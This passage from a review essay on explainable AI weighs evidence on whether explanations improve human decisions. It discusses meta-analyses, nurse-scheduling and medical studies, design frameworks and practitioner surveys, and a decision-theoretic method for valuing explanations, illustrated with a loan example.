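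The analysis uses Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). A lender that cared only about accuracy would, on average, have done better using only the more accurate of the officer and the system.

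Explanations made almost no difference to either comparison:

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to the kind of task, how the work is divided, and whether the person or the AI is better at it. Their data can't quite settle this, because the table compares experiments that used explanations with other experiments that didn't, and it groups every kind of explanation together. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, so an average difference near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that some help and others do harm.

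Relative skill mattered a great deal. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% the same while changing the task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
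| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation could help an experienced loan officer but not a trainee, even if both fully understood it.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines more directly what explanations add. The meta-analysis covers 27 articles on tasks in which people choose among fixed options. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than with unexplained AI advice (7,706 participants).

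Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference between them. This counts against any framework that treats choosing a method as the main decision. The choice could still matter for particular tasks, since a counterfactual could suit one task and an example another without either being better on average.

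Reviews of medical studies show why AI advice with explanations should be compared with the same advice without them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies on whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* looks more encouraging, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received the AI's help, so the gains may come from the advice rather than the explanation. In one, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with support from an AI that gave explanations, but that figure doesn't show what the accuracy would have been without the explanations.

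The imaging review also counts increased trust or confidence, found in 24 of 33 assessments, as a positive result. In the other review, which is more careful on this point, two studies found that explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the system or their understanding of it. The review treats this as desirable because it may make clinicians less likely to accept the mistake.

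### Hospital staff and their shift plans

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) reported a trial with people familiar with nurse scheduling. Their tool forecasts how much care a ward will need over the next 30 days and how many staff will be absent, then suggests changes to the shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift is overstaffed. The team developed it through repeated rounds of human-centred design, including a session with an experienced planner.

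Sixteen people at one hospital each reviewed six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. Twelve of the participants were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts, and four were nurses.

Staff mostly liked the reasons. Eleven found them meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice, though three hadn't noticed the reasons. Their behaviour hardly changed. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without.

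Eye-tracking glasses recorded one clear difference: with reasons on the screen, the median share of time spent looking at the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the reasons reassured people and replaced checking.

That interpretation is plausible, but staff may simply have needed time to read the longer advice. A good reason can also save someone from unnecessary checking. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it counted only how many suggestions staff accepted, not which suggestions were bad or whether staff caught them.

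The reasons also covered only staffing levels and regulations, though they were probably faithful because they came directly from the rule that had produced the suggestion. Several planners cared about which shifts their colleagues had asked for. The tool didn't consider those requests, so a longer explanation of the rule would not have helped.

The other half of the study tested whether staff could understand the uncertainty in a forecast. A line showed the forecast, and a shaded band around it showed the range of likely values, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast. When asked to pick the most uncertain days, staff often chose those when the band was highest instead of widest. A note explaining how to read the band didn't solve the problem.

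The band also reduced people's confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. This isn't necessarily bad, since confidence had no significant relationship with how well people read the forecasts. The more serious problem was that many people didn't know what to do about uncertainty. One participant's answer was to plan for extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict. A display that suggested this would probably be more useful than a better-drawn band.

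### Misreading, reassurance and steering

Technical training doesn't reliably protect people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about their use of SHAP and one other explanation tool. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A lender therefore can't assume that its developers, let alone its loan officers, will read a SHAP chart correctly.

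People may not notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran two studies, with 40 and 107 participants, in which non-technical users had to work out how a model behaved in general from SHAP-based explanations of individual outputs. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to show it. Asking loan officers whether an explanation was clear will mostly measure this illusion, so a lender that wants to know whether they understand its model should ask them to predict some scores.

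An explanation can also placate people, and it may need little content to do so. In Mohseni and colleagues' example, an empty reason made people comply. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research in which explanations made a system seem fairer even when it was unfair. In the lending example, a polite and accurate letter about missed payments could reassure a 22-year-old that the lender had treated them fairly, even though the formula puts nearly every applicant of that age at a disadvantage.

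Companies can steer people without writing anything false, because the comparison they choose can affect whether an explanation puts missed payments or income first. A lender with unreliable payment records could choose a comparison that put income first, so that applicants would think about their salaries instead of disputing the records. This explanation would pass a faithfulness test, and applicants might rate it as clear. To detect the problem, a tester would have to give the explanation to people whose records contained a mistake and count how many found the mistake.

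Deliberate steering is probably harder to study than accidental harm, since companies have little reason to publish tests of it. The experiment on persuasive and narrative explanations shows that the way an AI explains itself can change how often people follow it without improving their accuracy. An increase might still benefit a company that earns money when customers accept its recommendations.

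### Why the results are hard to compare

The claim that "explanations improved performance" can mean different things in different studies. One study may compare explained advice with no advice, while another compares it with the same advice unexplained. The studies may also use systems of different accuracy, and the invented loan figures show that this difference alone can turn a loss into a gain.

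Studies often test people other than the professionals who would use the AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven of the experiments simulated the AI. About half of the papers listed their participants or tasks as a limitation. Someone paid a small fee to judge made-up loan applications has less reason to check an explanation than a loan officer who is responsible for the decision. If effort and stakes matter as much as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, such studies could underestimate how carefully professionals would check. They could also miss pressures that make professionals check less, such as a long queue of applicants.

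*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) found that 69% of the evaluations in its sample tested a general idea about explanation, 24% were about evaluation methods, and only 7% were about a particular field of use. Studies of general ideas usually rely on simplified, fictional tasks. Such tasks make it easier to tell what caused a result, but harder to know whether it would hold in a hospital or a bank.

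Studies also use different measures. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found too little validation, standardisation and documentation. Researchers often evaluated a whole system without evaluating the explanation separately, so a participant who rates the system highly may just like its layout or its accurate predictions.

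The best measures of reliance require participants to decide before they see the AI's advice, so that researchers can calculate how often the advice corrects a mistake. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used this procedure. But deciding first is also one of the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so the procedure may reduce the over-reliance that researchers are trying to measure. People could rely on the AI more heavily in a real workplace, where its recommendation is usually on the screen from the start.

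### Designed explanations and raw output

According to the frameworks, an explanation designed for its audience will work better than a method's raw output. None of the experiments above gave professionals both versions during their own work and counted their correct decisions, so the evidence on this claim is indirect.

Changing the form of an explanation seems to achieve little by itself. Haag found no significant difference between types, and in the visual puzzles, readable prose did no better than a heatmap. The nurse-scheduling tool was carefully designed, but staff still accepted almost the same number of suggestions. Design can still be useful, since the team learned that planners wanted the tool to consider colleagues' requests, which refining a SHAP chart would not have revealed.

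Results were more promising when people decided before seeing the advice, which reduced over-reliance, and when explanations made errors easier to find, as they did in some mazes and logic questions. For the lender, this suggests asking officers for a first judgement on difficult cases, then showing the system's recommendation with a link to the payment record. Officers may dislike the extra step, so the lender should expect lower satisfaction scores and not treat them as proof of failure.

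The lender could also test the designed explanation fairly cheaply, using old applications whose outcomes it knows. One group of officers would see only the recommendation, a second would also see a standard SHAP chart, and a third would see the designed explanation instead of the chart. Each officer would need to review many wrong recommendations. With only four per officer, as in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study, a single lucky guess changes the share of errors an officer catches by 25 percentage points.

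## What do existing frameworks leave out?

A lender that runs such a test will learn whether one explanation helps its officers, but not how to design the next explanation, for applicants or for a different model. Frameworks are meant to guide that design. Dhar and colleagues justified theirs by arguing that no general, systematic framework existed.

By the end of 2025, there were at least 73 papers on frameworks for human-centred explanation, enough that researchers had started writing guiding questions to help people choose one. Some of these frameworks are general procedures. Liao and colleagues' four steps would work in most industries, and the six tasks in the British guidance apply to any organisation that makes decisions with AI.

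Dhar and colleagues' tables, the British guidance and the question-driven process all help a team narrow its options, but leave the final choice to the team's judgement. Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable, since no document can account for every lender's applicants. But a good framework should at least help with the decisions practitioners find hardest.

The disagreement may also be partly about what "framework" means. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (Fang, Yatani and Hornbæk, 2026) examines how researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) use the term. Some "frameworks" name and organise things, while others explain causes, predict outcomes, inspire ideas or give practitioners rules to follow. The labels are unreliable, because researchers sometimes call a framework "design" when its main purpose is conceptual. Only a framework with steps or rules would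 answer Dhar and colleagues' complaint, so designers could still lack instructions despite dozens of published frameworks.

### What 330 principles cover

*Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Hughes, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing principles for human-centred XAI. The team searched two databases for papers published before November 2023 and found 35 that proposed such principles, 246 in total. They split any principle that made more than one demand, such as that an explanation should be both timely and adapted to its reader, which brought the total to 330.

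The first author sorted the principles into 43 codes, with feedback from the other authors. An independent coder then repeated the sorting. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is usually considered substantial, but it leaves room for dispute about where many principles belong. The independent coder knew human-computer interaction well but not explanation algorithms, and some of the codes were hard to tell apart.

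| Area | Principles | Largest code | Smallest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods and what they show | 137 | Information used in the explanation (19) | Why this explanation, and examples of combined explanations (5 each) |
| Qualities of a good explanation | 88 | Adaptable (15) | Understandable (5) |
| People and their context | 54 | Types of bias (8) | The task (3) |
| The design process | 51 | Involving users and stakeholders (11) | Iterative design (2) |

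In the first area, 69 principles are about the content of the explanation. The rest are about explaining the system's purpose and limits (32), letting users question a particular explanation (21), or combining several explanations (15).

Only three principles in the collection are about the task, three about trade-offs, and two about repeated rounds of design. One of the task principles is to find the points in a clinical workflow where doctors face complex decisions, and to avoid giving them data they already know. This advice would have been useful for Dhar and colleagues' hospital chart, whose longest bar shows something the clinician has probably already read in the notes.

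The trade-off principles are less helpful. One is that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy, and improving its accuracy may make it harder to explain. Another is that designers should balance how well an explanation fits the reader's beliefs against its novelty and plausibility. Neither includes a method for finding the right balance.

These counts show what authors wrote about, but an important idea may need only one sentence. They also depend on how authors write. One paper supplied 42 principles, while Chromik and Butz's review supplied four. Three of the 35 papers account for 89 principles, more than a quarter of the total. The counts also depend on how the codes are divided. Hughes and colleagues have separate codes for the task, the user and the wider context, though even combined these contain only 13 principles.

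The collection of 35 papers also leaves out some of the best-known guidance, including XAIR and the question-driven process, which covers both iteration and trade-offs. The search terms included "design principles" and "design requirements" but not "guidelines", so the search may have missed other relevant work. The low counts therefore show that lists of principles rarely mention trade-offs or iteration, not that every framework ignores them.

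### Why the same advice appears everywhere

Of the 35 papers, 23 presented their principles as general, and no code consisted only of principles written for one application. Most codes drew on papers about both experts and non-experts. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the principles apply across domains and types of users.

The overlap between the codes is encouraging for anyone who wants a general framework, but they may overlap partly because they are so abstract. A cardiologist and a refused loan applicant would agree that an explanation should be "appropriately simple" but disagree about which sentences to cut. Hughes and colleagues say that this kind of simplicity is hard to design for or measure reliably, and they call for guidance on which qualities matter in which context. In an emergency, for example, a timely explanation may matter more than a traceable one, which shows how the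 system produced it.

Some of the overlap is also repetition. Hughes and colleagues point to two papers that both recommend traceable explanations, though one doesn't cite the other. Agreement between papers is weaker evidence when researchers rediscover the same idea without testing it.

Nine of the codes, including the goal of the explanation, whether anyone needs one, trade-offs and iterative design, contain only principles intended to be general. The 12 papers with advice for a specific application therefore contributed nothing to these codes. This is odd, because a team working on a real application can't avoid these decisions. For example, a lender has to decide whether its officers need an explanation for every routine approval, and knowing that the answer depends on the context isn't enough to decide.

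The sample may partly explain these gaps. Fifteen of the 35 papers are about healthcare, and 12 include clinicians among their expected users. The collection also ends in 2023, before much of the recent work on chatbots and agents. Seven principles recommend conversational explanations, but the collection offers little guidance on explaining the actions of an agent that, for example, edits loan records.

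### How practitioners choose and check explanations

Lists of principles would matter less if practitioners already had reliable habits. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that many don't. After ease of use, popularity was the most common reason for choosing a method, given by 16 of the 34 respondents. Respondents could give several answers when asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct:

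| Check | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Didn't check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 5 |
| Didn't check and weren't sure it was correct | 3 |

The most popular check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, has a serious weakness because an explanation can match what a banker believes about lending and still misdescribe the model. A faithful explanation might even look like a mistake if it contradicts those beliefs. The comparison can reveal problems in a model only if the team has another way to check that the explanations are faithful.

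Fifteen respondents said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. Nine were unsure how to set a method's parameters. With LIME, for instance, someone has to decide how similar a case must be to count as a neighbour, and this choice can affect the explanation. Most frameworks for explanation design only name a method, so they wouldn't have helped with this.

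The survey covers researchers better than product teams, since 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed nine people who used only readable models. All nine found them at least moderately helpful, and six had chosen them partly because of rigorous research, but three still had trouble explaining the results to end users. Nine people are too few to establish much, though it makes sense that an explanation from a readable model would match how the model works but still need translating for end users.

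### What machine-learning research supplies

Moshkovitz and colleagues' analysis of 617 conference papers shows why having many methods doesn't solve these problems. Only 11% of the papers claimed to formally define explainability, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 17% proposed a new way to measure the quality of explanations.

Researchers do produce tests for explanations, but only about a third of the survey's respondents had used a quantitative metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. That may be right, but the survey didn't ask respondents why they hadn't used one. Those who didn't know how to check an explanation might never have come across a suitable metric.

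Research also focuses on different methods from the ones people use. Feature attribution was the method of choice for 24 of the 34 respondents but the main subject of only 18% of the papers. The most common subject, at 31%, was concept-based explanation, which describes a model's behaviour through ideas a person might recognise, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Some difference is normal because new methods take time to reach practitioners, but it means fewer researchers are working on the problems people have with the tools they already use.

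These percentages describe only what papers claimed, and the researchers checked just 25 of the language model's answers by hand, about one for each of the 20 questions. The analysis also left out HCI conferences, where user studies are more common, so the low share of user studies describes machine-learning research, not the whole field.

### What people in industry ask for

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who explain models that process text, ten of them in industry. Eleven said current methods were not good enough for their purposes. All 15 used methods such as SHAP or LIME, which change the input and measure how the output changes.

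The interviewees described a lack of agreed definitions, established guidelines and standard ways to evaluate explanations. For example, seven used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and the others didn't. The interviewees also found that an explanation could be clear to them but meaningless to a client. Engineers could lack expertise too, as when one without medical training had to make sense of an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text.

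One remedy the interviewed practitioners suggested was to tailor explanations to each kind of user's needs and knowledge, which frameworks have recommended for years. Either the practitioners hadn't found these frameworks or the advice was too general to use, and the interviews don't show which. Only 14 of the 94 experts first contacted expressed interest, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

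In a study at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck, *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight engineers and researchers try to write down what an explanation should do. The participants were asked to use standard techniques from requirements engineering (RE), the part of software development that establishes what a system must do, and to think aloud as they worked on a driver-assistance feature.

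While collecting requirements, participants already disagreed about what an "explanation" was, and brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety, which were more familiar and easier to measure. When they analysed the driver's tasks, they struggled to see where an explanation belonged. They then found it hard to write testable requirements. When checking the requirements in the final stage, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanation would help someone make a decision. Those who checked for legal compliance struggled with the legal terms and had no lawyer to ask.

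A lender could easily have the same problem. If its requirement is "The system shall explain refusals clearly," no letter could definitely fail it. A testable version might be "After reading the letter, nine out of ten applicants can name the factor that counted most against them and know how to report a mistake." The lender might disagree with the nine-out-of-ten threshold, but the disagreement would be about a specific number.

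The Daimler Truck results are preliminary and come from one company, and no truck drivers took part. The participants also used general techniques, not a framework made for explanations. The XAI question bank might have given them the shared vocabulary they lacked. The study suggests that ordinary requirements work isn't enough, but it doesn't test whether existing explanation frameworks would fill the gap. Habiba and colleagues plan to develop their own framework and evaluate it with the same practitioners.

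### Guidance is reaching some teams

The situation across industry is less bleak. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. In studies from before 2022, teams that wanted to explain a model usually improvised. Since 2023, more teams have had formal goals, requirements and internal audits for explainability, and designers and programme managers often coordinate the work.

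Some practitioners credited Google's *People + AI Guidebook* with helping them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. Others now customise SHAP and LIME explanations to show the features that matter most to their stakeholders. Frameworks for explanation design recommend roughly this, though it isn't clear that these teams got the idea from a framework.

A team that adopts a process may not be able to carry it out. German practitioners in one of the reviewed studies described formal requirements for explainability, but the engineers at Daimler Truck had trouble writing testable ones. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack knowledge or training for responsible AI work, and a similar number mention weak organisational support. Recent ones still find people trusting explanations they have misread. Liao and colleagues recommend letting users' questions influence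 the choice of model, but teams tend to involve end users only after settling the main features, when it may be too late to change the model.

Deng and colleagues' review had to rely mostly on what practitioners said about their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. The review is good evidence that companies, especially Western ones, now take explanation more seriously, but it can't show that their explanations have improved.

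### Who tests the frameworks?

Researchers seem to prefer proposing frameworks to testing them. Fang and colleagues examined ten years of papers from CHI, a leading HCI conference, and found 615 in which the word "framework" was prominent. They sorted each paper by the main thing it did with a framework:

| Main activity | Papers |
|---|---|
| Created a new framework | 336 |
| Used an existing one | 152 |
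| Only mentioned one | 55 |
| Adapted an existing one | 44 |
| Tested an existing one | 24 |
| Reviewed how others had used one | 4 |

New frameworks outnumbered papers that mainly tested an existing one by 14 to 1. In 11 of the 24 tests, at least one author had also worked on the original framework, which leaves 13 independent tests in a decade.

The figures somewhat exaggerate the neglect. Each paper could count only once, so one that both proposed and tested a framework, as the XAIR paper did, would count only as creating one. Researchers also don't ignore each other's work, since 152 papers used an existing framework. But just 13 frameworks appeared repeatedly. The most used was about privacy and appeared in seven papers, and none of the 13 was about explaining AI. Frameworks for explanation are fairly new, so this may change.

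Frameworks usually advise designers to consider the audience and the task before choosing an explanation method. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 publications on interfaces that present explanations, and found that the choice of technique depended mostly on the type of model. Some techniques work only with certain models, but SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals work with many kinds, so designers often do have a choice. In 21 cases, the publication didn't specify the intended users.

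When evaluating these interfaces, researchers most often measured trust (33 uses), followed by understandability (30), usability (24) and satisfaction (20). None of the four directly measures whether people make better decisions.

Cappuccio and colleagues used their review to develop HERMES ("Human-cEnteRed developMent of Explainable user interfaceS"), which guides practitioners and researchers through designing and evaluating an explanation interface. It has the advantage of drawing on a wide range of published designs and considering the users, the model, the interface and the evaluation together. But if most published evaluations measured people's impressions, reviewing them can't show which designs improve decisions. In Fang and colleagues' data, about 55% of the papers whose main contribution was a survey of earlier work also created a new framework, as Cappuccio and colleagues did.

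### Where a lender would still get stuck

A lender that combined the best of these frameworks would know to identify its audiences, collect their questions, choose a faithful method and test the result, but it would still lack guidance on several decisions.

One thing existing frameworks leave out is what to do when two audiences' needs conflict. An auditor may want a lender to publish its scoring formula, while a fraud officer worries that applicants would use it to fake the right answers. One of the principles that Hughes and colleagues collected is to measure whether an explanation that meets one group's needs harms another group. This is a good start, but the lender also has to decide how much harm is acceptable and who gets to make that decision, since applicants will probably lose out if the lender decides alone.

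The frameworks also include too little about what the reader will do next. Their tables match methods to audiences or questions, but an applicant who wants to correct a record and one who wants to reapply next year belong to the same audience and may ask the same question. Liao and colleagues' process records people's reasons for asking, but the team using it has to work out for itself how those reasons should change the explanation.

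Most procedures also lack a standard for when an explanation is good enough to release. They call for testing and revision, but a team with a deadline can stop whenever users say they like the design. The Daimler Truck study suggests that teams won't easily set a standard for themselves.

Frameworks describe the people who receive an explanation in far more detail than the people who produce it. Somebody at the lender must turn a SHAP value into a sentence, get legal approval for it and check it again when the model changes. According to Deng and colleagues, technical staff often lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to colleagues, while designers and compliance staff struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can use. A framework that assumes these people already work well together will fail in many companies, even if its questions are good.

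There is little evidence that any framework leads to better explanations than a competent team would produce without it. Even the studies of XAIR did not settle this. In a proper comparison, several teams would design explanations for the same model, with only some of them using the framework, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes people caught with each design. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and publishing a new framework is much easier.

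## What would a principled method of explanation design require?

Even an expensive comparison between teams would settle little if they hadn't agreed what their explanations were for. A principled method would make a team decide that at the start, along with several other things that existing frameworks let it leave vague. It would need:

1. An explicit purpose. The lender states who will use the explanation and what they will do with it, for example "refused applicants will use the letter to find mistakes in their records".
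2. A claim that could prove false. "With one missed payment fewer, you would have got the loan" is one, because the lender can rerun the model and see. "The letter increases transparency" isn't.
3. A rule that links context to choice. Two teams with the same facts about the users, the task and the model should end up with similar explanations, or at least be able to find the step where they parted ways.
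4. A way to settle trade-offs, such as how much completeness to give up for a shorter letter.
5. A test in use, in which people do the real task and the team counts what they get right.

No current proposal meets all five, but several meet some of them.

### An explanation as help with a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information that is worth as much as it improves somebody's decisions. To evaluate one, a team first describes a decision task, which has four parts:

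- the possible states of the world, such as whether a patient has a disease
- the actions the decision maker can choose from
- a utility function, which gives a score to each action in each state
- the prior, which is the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case

The decision maker then sees the case's features, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation. The team uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often each piece of information occurs with each state.

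The team can now calculate the score of an ideal agent, an imaginary decision maker who knows all these probabilities, updates them correctly for each case and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Nobody with the same information can do better on average, so this score is an upper limit for real people. The baseline is the score the agent would get if it knew only the prior and so had to treat every case alike.

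The paper's main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and not doing a biopsy has a payoff of 0.5 either way. If the doctor knows only the 40% prior, a biopsy has an expected payoff of 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the best policy is to biopsy nobody.

Now suppose the patients' features split them into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk and the other with a 10% risk. The ideal agent biopsies the high-risk group for an expected 0.7 and leaves the low-risk group alone for 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the features are worth 0.1.

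Guo and colleagues call this gain the theoretic value of explanation. It depends on the task, not on any particular explanation. If even perfect use of the features would barely improve decisions, no explanation of them can help much, and a team can find that out before building anything.

Real doctors already use some of the information in the features. Without an explanation, a doctor might biopsy 40 of 50 high-risk patients and 10 of 50 low-risk ones, picking at random within each group. About 29 of those biopsies would find the disease, for an average payoff of (29 + 25) ÷ 100 = 0.54. If an explanation led the doctor to biopsy 45 high-risk patients and five low-risk ones instead, about 32 biopsies would find the disease, and the average payoff would rise to 0.57.

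| Value of the explanation | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The ideal agent's score with the features, minus its score with only the prior | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | The ideal agent's score with the features, minus its score if it sees only the doctor's unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | The doctor's score with the explanation, minus the doctor's score without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

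The human-complementary value is the room left for improvement after accounting for what doctors already notice. The calculation gives the doctor's decisions to the ideal agent rather than using the doctor's own score, because a person can notice the right things and still choose badly. Here the two scores happen to be the same. The behavioural value is the explanation's actual effect, which a team measures by randomly choosing who sees it.

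The other two values show that the explanation's gain of 0.03, which looks trivial by itself, was half of the improvement still available.

The comparison can also expose a badly designed study. If the doctor had started by ordering biopsies for everyone, the unaided score would have been 0.40, and an explanation that raised it to 0.57 would have a behavioural value of 0.17, which is more than the theoretic value. The doctor would have been doing worse than someone who knew only the prior, so telling the doctor that 40% of patients have the disease could have produced more than half of the gain.

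People may also have information the model lacks. For example, a loan officer may have heard that both missed payments happened during one hospital stay. To check for this, Guo and colleagues add people's unaided decisions to the model's inputs and see whether the ideal agent improves. If it does, the people know something extra, and the upper limit has to include it.

### X-rays, fake reviews and a model audit

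Guo and colleagues tried the method on hospital records with chest X-rays. They kept the payoffs above and used blood tests to determine who had heart problems. The features raised the ideal agent's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was room for explanations to help.

They then asked how much an ideal agent would learn from an explanation alone, without the X-ray. They compared four explanations: LIME, SHAP, the most similar case with the same prediction, and the most similar case with a different prediction. The agent would learn more from the similar cases than from LIME or SHAP, but all four fell well short of 0.12, so a doctor would still have to look at the X-ray.

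The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions on their own gave an ideal agent hardly more information than the prior did. But a fixed rule, not a doctor, made those decisions from findings in radiology reports, whose writers were describing an image rather than deciding on a biopsy. Nobody saw the explanations, so the behavioural value could not be measured. The example shows how the calculation works but gives little evidence of how much real doctors need explanations.

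The 0.12 also depends on how the researchers group similar images. They group them because every X-ray is different, so an agent that memorised past images and their outcomes would look perfect on those images but learn nothing about new ones. They pick the grouping that scores best while doing almost as well on cases held back for testing. Another way of grouping might yield more value.

For behavioural values, they reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and explanations helped:

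| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words that mattered most to the model, highlighted | 10 percentage points |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points |
| Random words, highlighted | 7 points |

The margin of error for randomly highlighted words overlaps with that for the real highlights, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with the model's reasons. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more closely. The framework measures a gain but not its cause, so a team should include a random or empty explanation in its trial.

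In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, explanations had not made teams more accurate. The reanalysis puts the explanations' behavioural values between −0.02 and 0.01. Almost none of the explanations contained anything useful that people's unaided decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing result, which is plausible, but they already knew the result when they did the analysis. A prediction published before a trial would be much better evidence.

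The last demonstration is an audit of a model's internals. The researchers trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. Judges read a piece of text generated by one of the models and decided which kind of model it came from. The explanations described the one to five most important features found by a sparse autoencoder. For an ideal agent, the value of the explanations rose up to three features and then levelled off. The judges' accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 points with three, four and five features respectively. The judges left most of the available information unused, and Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help.

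It might, but Qwen3-14B, a language model, judged in place of people, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. A human auditor could do much better or much worse.

### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

The paper also proves that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both.

This is because the agent could have worked the explanation out. For example, a loan officer who is an ideal agent sees the whole application and the score. These determine the SHAP values, so the officer would see the same chart whether or not the applicant was going to repay. Seeing it can't change the probability of repayment or which decision is best. An agent who has all of the model's inputs doesn't need the prediction either, since that is also a function of the inputs.

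So anyone who gives a SHAP chart to an officer with the full file is assuming that the officer can't use the file perfectly. That is a safe assumption, but it is worth asking in what way the officer falls short. Guo and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- The officer can't get everything out of the file. A chart may help by making the relevant information easier to find.
- The officer has an accurate idea of the odds but chooses carelessly, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation may help them judge whether the model is right about this case, so they know when to defer to it.
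- The officer has no idea how the features or the predictions relate to repayment. A chart can't help here because there is nothing to compare it with. This officer needs something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

A trainee on the first day is close to the third description, which suggests that a feature chart is a poor choice for beginners.

The proposition doesn't cover a refused applicant, who can't see the lender's file. Suppose one refusal in ten is due to a payment that the lender wrongly recorded as missed. An applicant who disputes the record gains 10 points if it is wrong and loses 2 points in wasted effort if it is right. Without an explanation, disputing has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so even an ideal agent wouldn't dispute the record. If the refusal letter lists the payments recorded as missed, the applicant can compare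 them with a bank statement and dispute only the false ones, for an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The explanation is therefore worth one point even to somebody who reasons perfectly, because it reveals an input they didn't have.

The proposition also doesn't apply to an explanation that brings in evidence from outside the model. A link to the document behind each missed payment gives the officer information that isn't in the file. This is a decent argument for adding such links rather than improving a chart.

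The framework also bears on whether an explanation can improve decisions without letting people verify the AI's recommendation. Fok and Weld hold that it can't, but Guo and colleagues disagree. A note that the model does badly on people with short credit histories doesn't help the officer verify the recommendation for this applicant, but it might prompt them to use their own knowledge of the case, which could help more than a detailed chart.

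### Purposes that are hard to score

One objection is that people also want explanations for reasons unlike those in the biopsy case, such as to contest a decision, learn something, or be treated with respect. It isn't clear how to score an explanation on any of these.

The paper's framework requires a true state of the world that the decision maker is uncertain about. Contesting a factual mistake easily meets this condition, as the dispute over the missed payment shows.

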